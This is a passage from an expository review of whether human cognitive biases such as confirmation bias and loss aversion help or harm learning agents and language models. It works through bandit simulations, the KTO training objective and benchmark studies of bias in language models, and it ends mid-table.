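Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve the selection problem themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved it for most decisions. Rich and colleagues answer that these processes would then have to solve the same problem. Evolution is a random search, and they argue that random search is subject to the same limits as other computation. Their argument assumes that random choices do not make NP-hard problems easy, which is slightly stronger than assuming that P differs from NP. Most computer scientists believe the stronger assumption, but nobody has proved it.

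Still, neither evolution nor an engineer has to solve every possible case. Rich and colleagues themselves suggest that the world may be "friendly", meaning that most problems that arise are easier than the worst case. For example, the newspaper company's problem becomes easy under diminishing returns, although Conitzer and Sandholm warn that many algorithms make no progress at first.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) tested learned selection by training a program to choose its own computations in three kinds of problem: when to stop, how to divide computation between options, and how to plan ahead. It came close to the best possible performance in all three. In an emergency management scenario, it remained useful even after they counted the time it spent on metareasoning. These results are consistent with the hardness proofs, which allow a method to do well on some families of problems.

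A designer can also run the search once and reuse the result many times. Testing 20 candidate heuristics on 1,000 recorded cases takes 20,000 trials, which is trivial for a computer. Finding the best order to apply all 20 in is much harder, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. The designer would have to settle for a good order, and could test it on new cases to see whether it is good enough.

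## Can a learning agent gain from confirmation bias or loss aversion?

A separate reason to build a human bias into an agent is that its own choices can be noisy. An agent that often picks the wrong option by accident may do better if it exaggerates how good the right one is, even with plentiful data and unlimited computation. Researchers have made this argument mainly for confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports an existing belief or choice.

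### A learning rule with two rates

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The simplest test is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly picks one of two arms, and each arm pays out with a probability that the agent doesn't know. It keeps an estimate *V* of each arm's value and updates the estimate after seeing a reward *R*:

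new *V* = *V* + *α*(*R* − *V*)

The learning rate *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward.

An agent with a confirmation bias has two learning rates. It uses the higher one, *α*₊, for outcomes that confirm its choice, either a better-than-expected result from the arm it picked or a worse-than-expected result from the other arm. It uses the lower one, *α*₋, for outcomes that contradict its choice. If the rates are 0.15 and 0.05 and the agent values the arm it just picked at 0.2, a reward of +1 raises that estimate to 0.32, while a reward of −1 lowers it only to 0.14. An unbiased agent with a single rate of 0.10 would move to 0.28 or 0.08.

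The rule comes from experiments on people. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues showed 20 volunteers the outcomes of both options after every choice. The volunteers learned more from good results of the option they had chosen and from bad results of the one they had rejected. A model with one learning rate for these confirming results and another for disconfirming results described their choices better than models with one rate or four. The interpretation is uncertain because, as Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran point out, a habit of repeating choices can look like biased learning. A designer can set that question aside and ask only whether the rule earns more reward.

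### Why distorted values can earn more

Many learning agents choose with the softmax rule, which picks the better of two arms with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*V*_better − *V*_worse)))

When *β* is 0, the agent picks at random. As *β* grows, it picks the arm with the higher estimate more reliably. Only the difference between the two estimates matters, so an agent with badly wrong estimates can still choose well if their difference is large and has the right sign.

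Suppose that one arm pays +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and that both pay −1 otherwise. The agent sees both outcomes each time, its learning rates are 0.15 and 0.05, and *β* is 4. If it has settled on the better arm, the estimate for that arm stops moving on average when the upward and downward steps balance:

0.6 × 0.15 × (1 − *V*) = 0.4 × 0.05 × (1 + *V*)

This gives *V* = 0.64, although the arm's true average is 0.2. The same calculation gives −0.64 for the other arm, whose true average is −0.2. The table shows how the agent chooses with these estimates, and what happens if it has settled on the worse arm instead.

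| Agent | Estimate for better arm | Estimate for worse arm | Picks better arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | +0.20 | −0.20 | 83% | 0.13 |
| Biased, settled on the better arm | +0.64 | −0.64 | 99% | 0.20 |
| Biased, settled on the worse arm | −0.33 | +0.33 | 7% | −0.17 |

The bias nearly removes accidental mistakes if the agent starts out right, but it can also preserve an early error. If more than about 17% of biased agents were in the bad state at a given time, they would earn less on average than unbiased ones.

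Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, calculated when a false belief can sustain itself. For an agent that always picks the arm with the higher estimate, the ratio *α*₊/*α*₋ has to exceed

√[(1/*p*_worse − 1) / (1/*p*_better − 1)]

where each *p* is an arm's probability of paying out. For the arms above, the critical ratio is 1.5, so a ratio of 3 is well past it. For arms that pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the critical ratio is 9, because the evidence against a mistake is so much stronger.

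Noisy choices make the trap easier to leave, because when the agent picks the better arm by accident, good results from that arm count as confirmation and get the higher learning rate. With *β* = 4 and rates of 0.15 and 0.05, these accidents are just frequent enough to weaken the false belief, so the agent slowly leaves the state in the last row of the table. If *β* is above about 5, or if the rates are 0.17 and 0.03, the false belief persists on average and the agent needs a run of luck to escape.

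Lefebvre and colleagues tested the rule in simulations with 45 pairs of payout probabilities and runs of 4 to 1,024 choices. They compared it with an unbiased agent that averages all the rewards it has seen, which is the best method if choices are free of noise and the probabilities never change. Without noise, the unbiased agent earned about 0.2% more. When the noise, measured as a "temperature" of 1/*β*, was 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the biased agent earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more. The best ratio between the two rates rose from 2 with no noise to 7 at a temperature of 0.3. With still more noise, all agents chose almost at random and the differences disappeared.

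In another simulation, a wider gap between the estimates also sped up decisions. Even a bias strong enough to lower accuracy increased the reward per unit of time, because the agent moved on quickly from its mistakes. Lefebvre and colleagues warn that this may hold only where rewards are larger than penalties.

Tarantola, Folke and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion from several million simulated experiments in *Confirmation bias optimizes reward learning*, provided the agent doesn't ignore disconfirming feedback completely. This condition is needed because if *α*₋ is 0, the update rule can only raise the estimate for the chosen arm and lower the estimate for the other. An agent that starts with the wrong arm then becomes more certain with every confirming result. In their experiments with people, participants looked most often at rewards they had missed, which slightly weakened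 the bias.

### Why not remove the noise?

An engineer can get the same benefit more simply by raising *β*. The bias widens the gap between the estimates from 0.40 to 1.27, and the softmax rule multiplies that gap by *β*, so raising *β* from 4 to about 13 has the same effect on an unbiased agent with accurate estimates. That agent picks the better arm 99% of the time, and it can't get stuck with a false belief, because its estimates move towards the true averages whichever arm it picks.

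The unbiased agent does need accurate estimates for this. With a constant learning rate of 0.10, the gap between its estimates would vary around 0.40 with a standard deviation of about 0.32, and a high *β* would turn many of those fluctuations into wrong choices. The agent should lower its learning rate as it gains experience, as the unbiased agent does in Lefebvre and colleagues' simulations.

Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased agent can do as well as a biased one whose decisions are noisier, so they do not call any level of confirmation bias beneficial in general. They were asking why evolution has left people with the bias, and a brain may be unable to make its decisions less noisy. In a program, the designer usually sets *β*, which controls this noise.

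An agent that sees only the outcomes of its own choices has to try other options now and then to learn about them, so designers sometimes want noise in its decisions. A bias that makes the agent stick to its favourite reduces this exploration. The bias also does not help with errors that happen after the decision. If a robot's gripper picks up the neighbouring part 5% of the time, it will do so however strongly the program is weighted towards the right one. The bias is useful only against noise that enters while the agent compares its estimates and that the designer can neither reduce nor offset by multiplying the estimates, which is a narrow case in software.

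*Ambiguity and confirmatory reward learning* proposes a benefit that does not depend on noisy choices. The preprint considers outcomes that an agent cannot clearly read as good or bad, and likens interpreting them through prior beliefs to filling in missing data. Suppose a delivery service is on time 80% of the time and one parcel's tracking record is lost, with records equally likely to go missing for late and punctual parcels. The best guess is an 80% chance that the parcel arrived on time. This guess matches the earlier belief, but it follows from ordinary probability and needs no distortion. The agent would go wrong if it then counted the guess as new evidence that the service is reliable.

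### When the agent sees less, or watches others

The bandit above shows the outcomes of both arms, which is unusual outside the laboratory. An advertiser that shows a customer one advertisement does not learn whether the customer would have clicked on another. When Lefebvre and colleagues hid the outcome of the rejected arm, the only bias left to the two-rate rule was learning faster from good surprises than from bad ones. This bias helped when both arms gave a reward less than half the time and hurt when both gave one more than half the time.

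An optimistic agent, which learns faster from good surprises than from bad ones, can exaggerate the difference between poor options but understate the difference between good ones, because its estimates cannot rise above the largest possible reward. Suppose that it learns three times as fast from good surprises. If two arms give +1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and −1 otherwise, their true averages are −0.4 and −0.8. The agent's estimates settle at about +0.13 and −0.50, which widens the gap from 0.4 to 0.63. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the true averages are 0.8 and 0.4, but the estimates settle at about 0.93 and 0.75, which narrows the gap from 0.4 to 0.18. A designer who does not know how often the arms will give +1 therefore cannot know whether optimism will help.

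An agent can learn about options it did not choose by watching others choose them. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, 2024) simulated groups of 1 to 20 agents that saw one another's choices and rewards. It compared biased agents, with learning rates of 0.15 and 0.05, with unbiased agents, with a learning rate of 0.10. All agents had a *β* of 4, based on earlier experiments with people. The arms gave rewards with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 in a poor environment, 0.6 and 0.4 in a mixed one, and 0.9 and 0.7 in a rich one.

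Over 100 choices, the biased agents earned more in most conditions. The exceptions were groups of fewer than four agents in the rich environment and single agents in the mixed one. In small groups, few agents try the worse arm, so its estimate stays too high and the ceiling on estimates narrows the gap between the arms, as it does for a single optimist. Larger groups see more bad outcomes from the worse arm, which lowers its estimate.

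A stronger bias split the results into a good and a bad regime. In the rich environment, Bergerot and colleagues ran pairs of agents for 1,000 choices with learning rates of 0.18 and 0.02. Some agents ended up with a large gap between their estimates and chose very well, while others could hardly tell the arms apart. By the end, an agent picked the better arm with an average probability of 0.69, compared with 0.85 for an unbiased agent. In groups of five, the figures were 0.95 with the weaker bias, 0.87 with the stronger one and 0.84 with none. Pairs in the mixed and rich environments often split, with one agent in each regime. In the poor environment, there was no bad regime at any bias strength. Overall, agents chose best when the ratio between the learning rates was between 2 and 3.

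These simulations show that information from others can make a moderate bias safer. They leave open whether the bias would still help if the designer reduced the noise by choosing a higher *β*, since the biased and unbiased agents had the same imposed noise. Bergerot and colleagues also ran noisier agents and found that the pairs no longer split below a critical value of *β*, although small biased groups still did worse than unbiased ones in the rich environment.

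Engineers already use a related asymmetry in teams of learning agents. Bergerot and colleagues mention hysteretic Q-learning and lenient learning, which improve coordination by making each agent slow to downgrade an action after a bad result. For example, two robots can lift a table only if both lift at once. If one lifts while the other is still trying something else, the attempt fails, and a robot that learned fully from the failure might give up the right action. Many failures reflect the partner's inexperience, which justifies a lower learning rate for bad results without any appeal to human psychology.

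### When the rewards change

Confirmation bias should be harmful when a good option turns bad, because the first evidence of the change is disconfirming. Suppose the two arms' probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, swap after both agents have settled on the better arm. The unbiased agent's estimates cross after about seven choices on average. The biased agent's estimate for its old favourite falls from 0.64 towards 0.33, but on average it stays above the estimate for the other arm as long as the agent keeps choosing the old favourite. The agent switches only after it picks the other arm by accident or has a run of bad luck with its favourite.

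Surprisingly, the bias still helped in the changing environments that Lefebvre and colleagues simulated, which had one reversal, three reversals or probabilities that drifted a little with every choice. In all three, the best biased agents earned more than the best unbiased agents when choices were noisy, but no biased agent earned significantly more than the best unbiased one when choices were free of noise. The gain again came from protection against noise, and it outweighed the slower switching. But these comparisons used the best pair of learning rates for each environment, which an agent would not know beforehand. Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a ratio of about 3, which Tarantola and colleagues found in people, would reduce rewards for an agent that chooses accurately in a changing environment.

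Chierchia, Soukupová and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence*, tested 77 people aged 11 to 32. Older participants chose more accurately while the rewards were stable, but age helped less when the rewards reversed halfway through. The results do not show that confirmation bias caused this difference. A bias that grew with age would produce this pattern, but in the best-fitting model the bias stayed about the same with age while the choices became less noisy.

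Adjusting the learning rate is a more direct way for a machine to cope with change. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, explain that the rate should be high when an option is new, fall as experience builds up, and rise again after a sudden change. An agent that follows this rule gives more weight to surprising evidence when its old estimates have become unreliable, whereas an agent with a fixed confirmation bias discounts that evidence.

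### Two human inferences in a spam filter

*A machine learning model with human cognitive biases* (Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa, 2018) describes a spam filter with two human inference biases built in. Symmetry bias is the tendency to reverse an "if–then" statement, such as going from "if it rains, the ground gets wet" to "if the ground is wet, it has rained". Mutual-exclusivity bias is the tendency to negate both halves, as when a child who hears "if you don't tidy your room, you can't play" infers that they can play if they tidy it.

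Taniguchi and colleagues started from naive Bayes, a standard filter that multiplies together the evidence from each word. Let *a* be the share of spam messages that contain a given word, and *c* the share of legitimate messages that do. Let *b* = 1 − *a* and *d* = 1 − *c* be the shares without the word. Ordinary naive Bayes uses *a* as the probability of the word in spam. The biased version replaces it with

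[*a* + *bd*/(*b* + *d*)] / [*a* + *b* + *ac*/(*a* + *c*) + *bd*/(*b* + *d*)]

The formula comes from a psychological model whose results correlate closely with people's judgements of cause and effect. Its effect on the filter is easier to see after a little algebra. For legitimate messages, *a* changes places with *c* and *b* with *d*, which leaves the bottom of the fraction unchanged. A filter compares the two classes, so the bottom cancels out and the evidence from a word becomes

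(*a* + *k*) / (*c* + *k*), where *k* = *bd*/(*b* + *d*)

The two human biases therefore add the same number, *k*, to both frequencies. If "casino" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages, the ratio between them is 20 in ordinary naive Bayes but only about 1.4 in the biased filter with *k* = 0.44. If the word has never appeared in a legitimate message, the ordinary ratio is infinite and that word alone could decide the classification, while the biased ratio is only about 1.45.

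This caution is useful when a filter has seen few messages, because a word may be missing from one class by chance. Statisticians get a similar effect by "smoothing", for example by adding one to every word count. Ordinary smoothing has less effect as the data grow, but *k* stays near 0.5 for rare words however many messages the filter sees. In this respect the formula resembles the infinitely strong priors behind tallying. The paper doesn't describe comparing its formula with tuned smoothing, so the results cannot show that the formula's psychological origin added anything.

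Taniguchi and colleagues trained the filters on small samples from two public email collections and compared them with five standard methods, including random forests and a small neural network. The biased filter was more accurate than ordinary naive Bayes both when half the messages were spam and when only 17% were. As the share of spam in the training data fell, several of the other methods missed more spam, while the biased filter continued to perform well.

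In a harder test, the researchers kept the number of spam messages in the training data at 25 and added more and more legitimate ones. The biased filter caught less and less spam, while ordinary naive Bayes did not have this problem. An enhanced version of the biased filter stayed accurate and had the best overall score. But it also used word density, the share of all word occurrences in a class that a given word accounts for, which is not a human bias. Taniguchi and colleagues conclude that human biases alone may not be powerful enough. A later paper, *Self-incremental learning vector quantization with human cognitive biases*, describes a different kind of classifier with the same two biases built in.

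### Loss aversion in the training of language models

Loss aversion means that people give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. It is part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of decisions under risk. In the theory's 1992 version, a typical person values a gain of *x* dollars at *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* dollars at −2.25 × *x*^0.88. Winning $100 is then worth about 58 units and losing $100 about −129.

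In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) used prospect theory to design a training objective for language models, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. A common earlier method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs pairs of answers to the same question, labeled by which one people preferred. KTO needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down for each answer, which is cheaper to collect.

For each answer, let *r* be the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give it than it was before this training. The reference point *z* is an average of such changes. KTO then assigns a value to each answer:

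- *λ*₊ × *σ*(*s*(*r* − *z*)) for an answer with a thumbs up
- *λ*₋ × *σ*(*s*(*z* − *r*)) for an answer with a thumbs down

Here *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *s* sets how quickly it flattens. Training raises the total value, which makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The two weights control loss aversion. If *λ*₋ is larger than *λ*₊, the model learns more from bad answers than from good ones.

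Ethayarajh and colleagues set both weights to 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. This is easy to miss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, says that a thumbs down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs up because people feel losses more strongly, but gives equal default weights.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and with one model it scored 13.5 points higher on school mathematics. To find out whether loss aversion would improve KTO further, the researchers trained that model on equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers. They varied the weight on thumbs-up answers and kept the weight on thumbs-down answers at 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests.

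| Weight of bad answers relative to good ones | General knowledge | School mathematics | Programming | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 1.33 : 1 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 : 1 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1 : 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 1 : 2 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

The setting in the first row is closest to human loss aversion, and it lowered the model's score on hard reasoning by 22 points. Equal weights were best on every test except programming. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that favouring gains generally works better than favouring losses, and they recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. These results do not clearly support that preference, since favouring gains also lowered the scores in mathematics and reasoning. The researchers suggest that loss aversion may help where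 avoiding harm matters most, such as preventing toxic answers, but this experiment did not test that.

Other parts of prospect theory mattered more. Removing the reference point lowered the scores in mathematics and hard reasoning by about 4 points each. Replacing the S-shaped curve with one that flattens on only one side lowered them by 11.0 and 9.4 points, and replacing it with a straight line reduced the reasoning score to 6.1%. The S-shape has a statistical advantage, independent of psychology. Answers that conflict sharply with everything else the model has learned fall where the curve is flat, so they have almost no effect on training. This helps when those answers are mislabeled, as some will be, but it may also exclude difficult but correct examples.

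The later paper *Linear-DPO* (2026) compares curves for training image generators and warns that a "loss-averse" curve, log *σ*(*x*), can make training unstable and sensitive to noisy preferences. Here *x* is the model's score for the preferred image minus its score for the other one. The paper says the curve amplifies updates on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, but the curve actually shrinks them, since its slope is 0.99 at *x* = −5 and 0.007 at *x* = 5. A mislabelled pair, which the model seems to rank wrongly, therefore keeps producing updates at nearly full strength. This is a plausible reason for the instability, and it fits the drop that Ethayarajh and colleagues found with the same curve. But the *Linear-DPO* comparison changes the whole shape of the curve, so the KTO experiment with different weights is a better test of loss aversion.

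Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that DPO and another popular method, PPO, succeed partly because they already contain human-like biases. Both methods did better than two others that lack the required mathematical form, but the difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. Four methods that differ in many ways are too few to identify the cause. *Humanline* (2025) counts all the commonly used objectives as prospect-theoretic, so the label is little help in choosing among them. It shifts the focus from loss aversion to how people misjudge probabilities, another part of prospect theory.

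It is still useful to ask whether a model should learn more from failure than from success, and engineers now study this without assuming that people have the right balance. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests models that learn only from correct answers and models that learn only from wrong ones. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) does the same with three kinds of language model and compares the results with those of a method that uses both.

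### Biased traders in a random market

*Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (He, 2026) tests whether human biases would help a trading agent. The agent could buy, sell or hold a single asset, and its reward was the change in the value of its portfolio. The paper models loss aversion by multiplying every negative reward by a number between 1 and 3, and overconfidence by having the agent try fewer random actions after a run of gains.

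Neither bias brought a consistent gain. Multiplying losses by 1.5 or 2 did not reliably improve the results, and multiplying them by 2.5 or 3 made the results worse. The unbiased agent did not make a profit either.

The experiment could not have shown a real gain, because He simulated the prices as a random walk. Each of the 200 prices was the previous one plus a random change that averaged zero. If an agent holds *h* units, its expected profit over the next step is *h* × 0 = 0, however the agent chose *h*. No learning rule can find a pattern in such prices, so lasting differences in profit between agents came from luck or from the way He set up and scored them. The same applies to the finding that agents did better if they started with some of the asset, which He presents as a useful lesson about training. In a random walk, an agent profits from holding an asset only if the price happens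 to rise.

Loss aversion could still have made the agent trade less. The price changes had a standard deviation of 1, so an agent that counts losses double gets an average reward of about −0.4 per step for each unit it holds. It should learn to hold nothing, which avoids risk but earns nothing. If the program's owner minds losses twice as much as gains, that is the right result, and the extra weight should be part of the program's goal. If the owner wants the highest average return, a useful test needs prices with a pattern to learn and a later period to check whether the agent has learned it.

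## Which human biases do language models show, and does removing them help?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, then from examples and ratings that people supplied. This training can give them human errors of judgement that no designer chose for a task. Developers usually treat these biases as faults. Whether removing them helps depends on which biases a model has and how often the shortcut behind each one gives the right answer.

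### Measuring a bias

Researchers usually ask a model two versions of a question that differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. The detail may be an arbitrary number (an anchor), a description in terms of gains or losses (a frame), or a label marking one option as the status quo (a default).

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models two classic questions from Kahneman and Tversky. In the gain version, someone who has received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and a coin flip for another $1,000. In the loss version, someone who has received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip that loses either $1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer a total of $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people still take the certain amount in the gain version and gamble in the loss version.

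Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, asked each version ten times and turned the difference into a score:

*s* = *k* × (average answer with the cue − average answer without it) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of points on the answer scale, and *k* is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's. For example, if a model recommends a budget on an 11-point scale, and its average choice rises from option 5 to option 7 when the prompt mentions an irrelevant high figure, its score is 2/10, or 0.2.

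A simpler method is to label the answers in advance. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses three-option questions and scores the fully biased answer 1, an ambiguous answer 0.5 and the correct answer 0. This works only if the researcher has correctly identified which answer is biased, and the score alone doesn't show what the model would have chosen without the cue.

### Eight biases in 45 models

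In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) used labelled answers to test 45 models on 220 scenarios they had written with psychologists, collecting 2.8 million responses. In one scenario, the user has just heard about a plane crash and asks whether to take a flight. The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

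How often answers were biased depended as much on the type of bias as on the model. On average, about 12% of answers showed confirmation bias, but 53% showed representativeness bias, for example by guessing from someone's tattoos and baggy shirt that he was the photographer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the overall share of biased answers fell from 57% with 0.5 billion parameters to 31% with 32 billion, and was still 31% with 72 billion. More detailed prompts lowered availability bias from 28% to 13%, but raised overattribution, the habit of explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances, from 33% to as much as 48%.

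These percentages are hard to interpret because the test had no control versions. In one scenario, people start laughing as the user walks into a room, and the model has to say whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that picked at random would be scored as biased two-thirds of the time. The weakest models may have been confused rather than biased. Another scenario offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble worth 150 on average, and the test counts choosing the certain coins as a bias. Expected utility theory allows a cautious person to prefer them. It does rule out choosing differently when only the wording changes, but detecting that requires at least two versions of the question.

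### Do better models have fewer biases?

Early evidence suggested that human biases in language models might disappear by themselves. Kraishan recounts that Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski found in 2023 that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Two of those researchers had proposed building human biases into machines a year earlier.

Bini and colleagues found that, among models from 2023 and 2024, the pattern depended on the type of question. On questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, larger and newer models were more often right. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. On questions about preferences, such as the pair about gains and losses, these models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions, and the older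 Claude 2 to one. With so few questions these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that a single bias score can hide opposite trends.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models are less susceptible to anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a comparison of 11 models in which the larger and reasoning models were less susceptible, and a similar result by Takenami and colleagues for price negotiations. But it also cites Lou and Sun, who found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the models were prompted to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

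In October 2026, Kraishan directly tested whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to irrelevant cues, using 30 management scenarios and seven models from four families. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not the strongest available by then. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a counterpart that answered immediately, which for GPT-5.1 and Claude was the same model with reasoning switched off. The reasoning versions were slightly more sensitive to the cues in all four families, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either, though the amounts were modest. Claude used about 600 tokens on average at the highest setting, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 whatever limit Kraishan requested.

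Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's, with an average score of +0.16. Framing scored −0.34, so the models responded to the wording in the opposite way from people. Such a model would pass a test for the human error alone, even though its answers depend on the wording. Knipper and colleagues may have counted some of these reversed effects as resistance to bias. In their data, the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave biased answers 20% of the time, compared with 31% for Qwen2.5-32B, and the gap was widest for framing.

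Loss aversion had the largest average score in magnitude, −0.59, but it varied so much across the five scenarios that the result is uncertain. Kraishan suggests that a program maximising its average payoff would produce the same reversal on these questions. If so, the reversal is a sensible response to the payoffs and not a bias. The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models ignores the sign of each score, so a model that used reasoning to find the better payoff would count as more biased. The finding that reasoning doesn't help is therefore better supported for anchoring than for all six biases together.

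### Where the biases come from

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and often on people's ratings of its answers. Either stage could introduce a bias. Human writing contains anchored estimates and stereotypes, and people who rate answers may prefer ones that reflect their own biases.

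Itay Itzhak and colleagues have found evidence that language models can acquire biases during both pretraining and instruction tuning. According to Kraishan, they showed in 2024 that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can introduce biases that the pretrained model lacked. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, cites their 2025 work for the view that models inherit cognitive biases from pretraining data, because the patterns of human language reflect human errors.

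A researcher can test whether biases come mainly from pretraining or fine-tuning by taking two pretrained models and fine-tuning a separate copy of each on each of two instruction sets, which gives four models. If models with the same pretraining have more similar biases than models with the same instructions, the biases come mainly from pretraining. The opposite result would mean that fine-tuning matters more. Comparing products from different companies can't show which stage is responsible, because the products differ in both.

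The two findings are compatible, since fine-tuning can strengthen existing tendencies or add to them. But they make some popular explanations look too simple. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human. The newer models Kraishan tested have presumably had plenty of this training, yet their responses to gains and losses moved away from the human pattern. Kraishan suggests that training for "rational" answers has pushed the models past neutrality. Neither study compared models before and after fine-tuning, so both explanations remain guesses.

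### Biases that are stronger than people's

Some of the models' biases are stronger than the human versions, and others have no clear human counterpart. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show stronger cognitive biases than people do in moral decisions. Moral dilemmas can, for example, bring out omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than an equally harmful act.

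The order of the options can also have a large effect on what a model chooses. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on opinion questions. The models chose the first option about 78% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. When they compared two items, between 30% and 66% of their choices depended on which came first. Huang and colleagues attribute the preference for the first option to fine-tuning, but they tested only fine-tuned models.

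The inventory study *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) has both a correct answer and human results for comparison. A shop orders *q* units of a product at cost *c*, sells them at price *p*, and throws away whatever is left. One more unit is worth ordering as long as its price times the chance of selling it exceeds its cost. The best order is therefore the one for which

probability that demand is at most *q* = (*p* − *c*)/*p*

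The price was 12 francs, and demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. With a cost of 3, the right side of the formula is 0.75 and the best order is about 225. With a cost of 9, it is 0.25 and the best order is about 75. Each model played 15 rounds at a time and learned the actual demand after each one. The table gives the average orders when the prompt didn't include the formula.

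| | Cost of 3 francs | Cost of 9 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| People, in an experiment from 2000 | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

People order too close to the middle of the range, but they order less when the cost rises. When the cost tripled, GPT-4 reduced its order by only 7 units, and LLaMA-8B increased its order. Ordering too much is expensive when the margin is low. At a cost of 9 francs, ordering 75 units earns about 114 francs a round on average, while the typical human order of 134 earns about 46 and GPT-4's order of 175 loses about 84.

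The models also chased recent demand. After their largest misses, people moved their next order towards the latest demand 17% or 38% of the time, depending on which cost they had seen first. GPT-4 did so 86% or 93% of the time. The gap is partly because people often left their orders unchanged, while the models rarely did. The prompt states the demand probabilities, so the latest demand doesn't help predict the next one, unlike last week's figure in flu forecasting.

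Liu and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4o, which they call a "paradox of intelligence". The two were about equally bad without the formula. The difference appeared when the prompt contained the formula and demand ranged from 901 to 1,200. With the low cost, the best order in that range was 1,125. GPT-4o ordered 1,126 on average and GPT-4 ordered 1,112. They describe GPT-4's error as only 1.2%, but the best order is 75 units above the middle of the range, and GPT-4's average order was only 61 units above it.

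GPT-4's explanations suggest a reason. It sometimes calculated the right order quantity and then changed it, in one case from 225 to 210, to reduce the risk of leftover stock. This fits other evidence that extra reasoning can make an answer worse. But GPT-4o is the later model, and the two differ in their training as well as in how much they deliberate, so the result doesn't show that more intelligent models are more biased.

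### Telling a model which bias to look for

In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that some cognitive biases can improve a language model's decisions when kept in balance. They wrote 205 multiple-choice questions, each designed to trigger one of eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy or the sunk cost fallacy. They asked each question in three ways: without help, with an instruction to look for cognitive biases, and with an instruction naming the bias that question targeted.

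In their results, by contrast, models did better on these questions the less they relied on the shortcut. When GPT-4 had to choose an answer, it got 33.2% right without help, 68.3% with the general instruction and 79.0% when the prompt named the bias. Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 44.4% to 80.0%, and LLaMA3-70B from 22.4% to 50.2%.

Zhong and colleagues also let the models answer "I am not sure". They define accuracy and error rate as shares of the questions answered, so the two should add up to 100%. For GPT-4 with the bias named, they report 93.5% and 3.9%, which add up to 97.4%. The error rates are in fact shares of all 205 questions. If *A* is the accuracy among answered questions and *E* is the share of all questions answered wrongly, then

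share of questions answered = *E*/(1 − *A*)

This gives 0.039/0.065, or 60%, and the paper's detailed counts confirm it. The table shows GPT-4's results on this basis.

| Instruction | Correct when forced to answer | Answered when free to abstain | Correct among those answered | Correct among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 74.6% | 48.4% | 36.1% |
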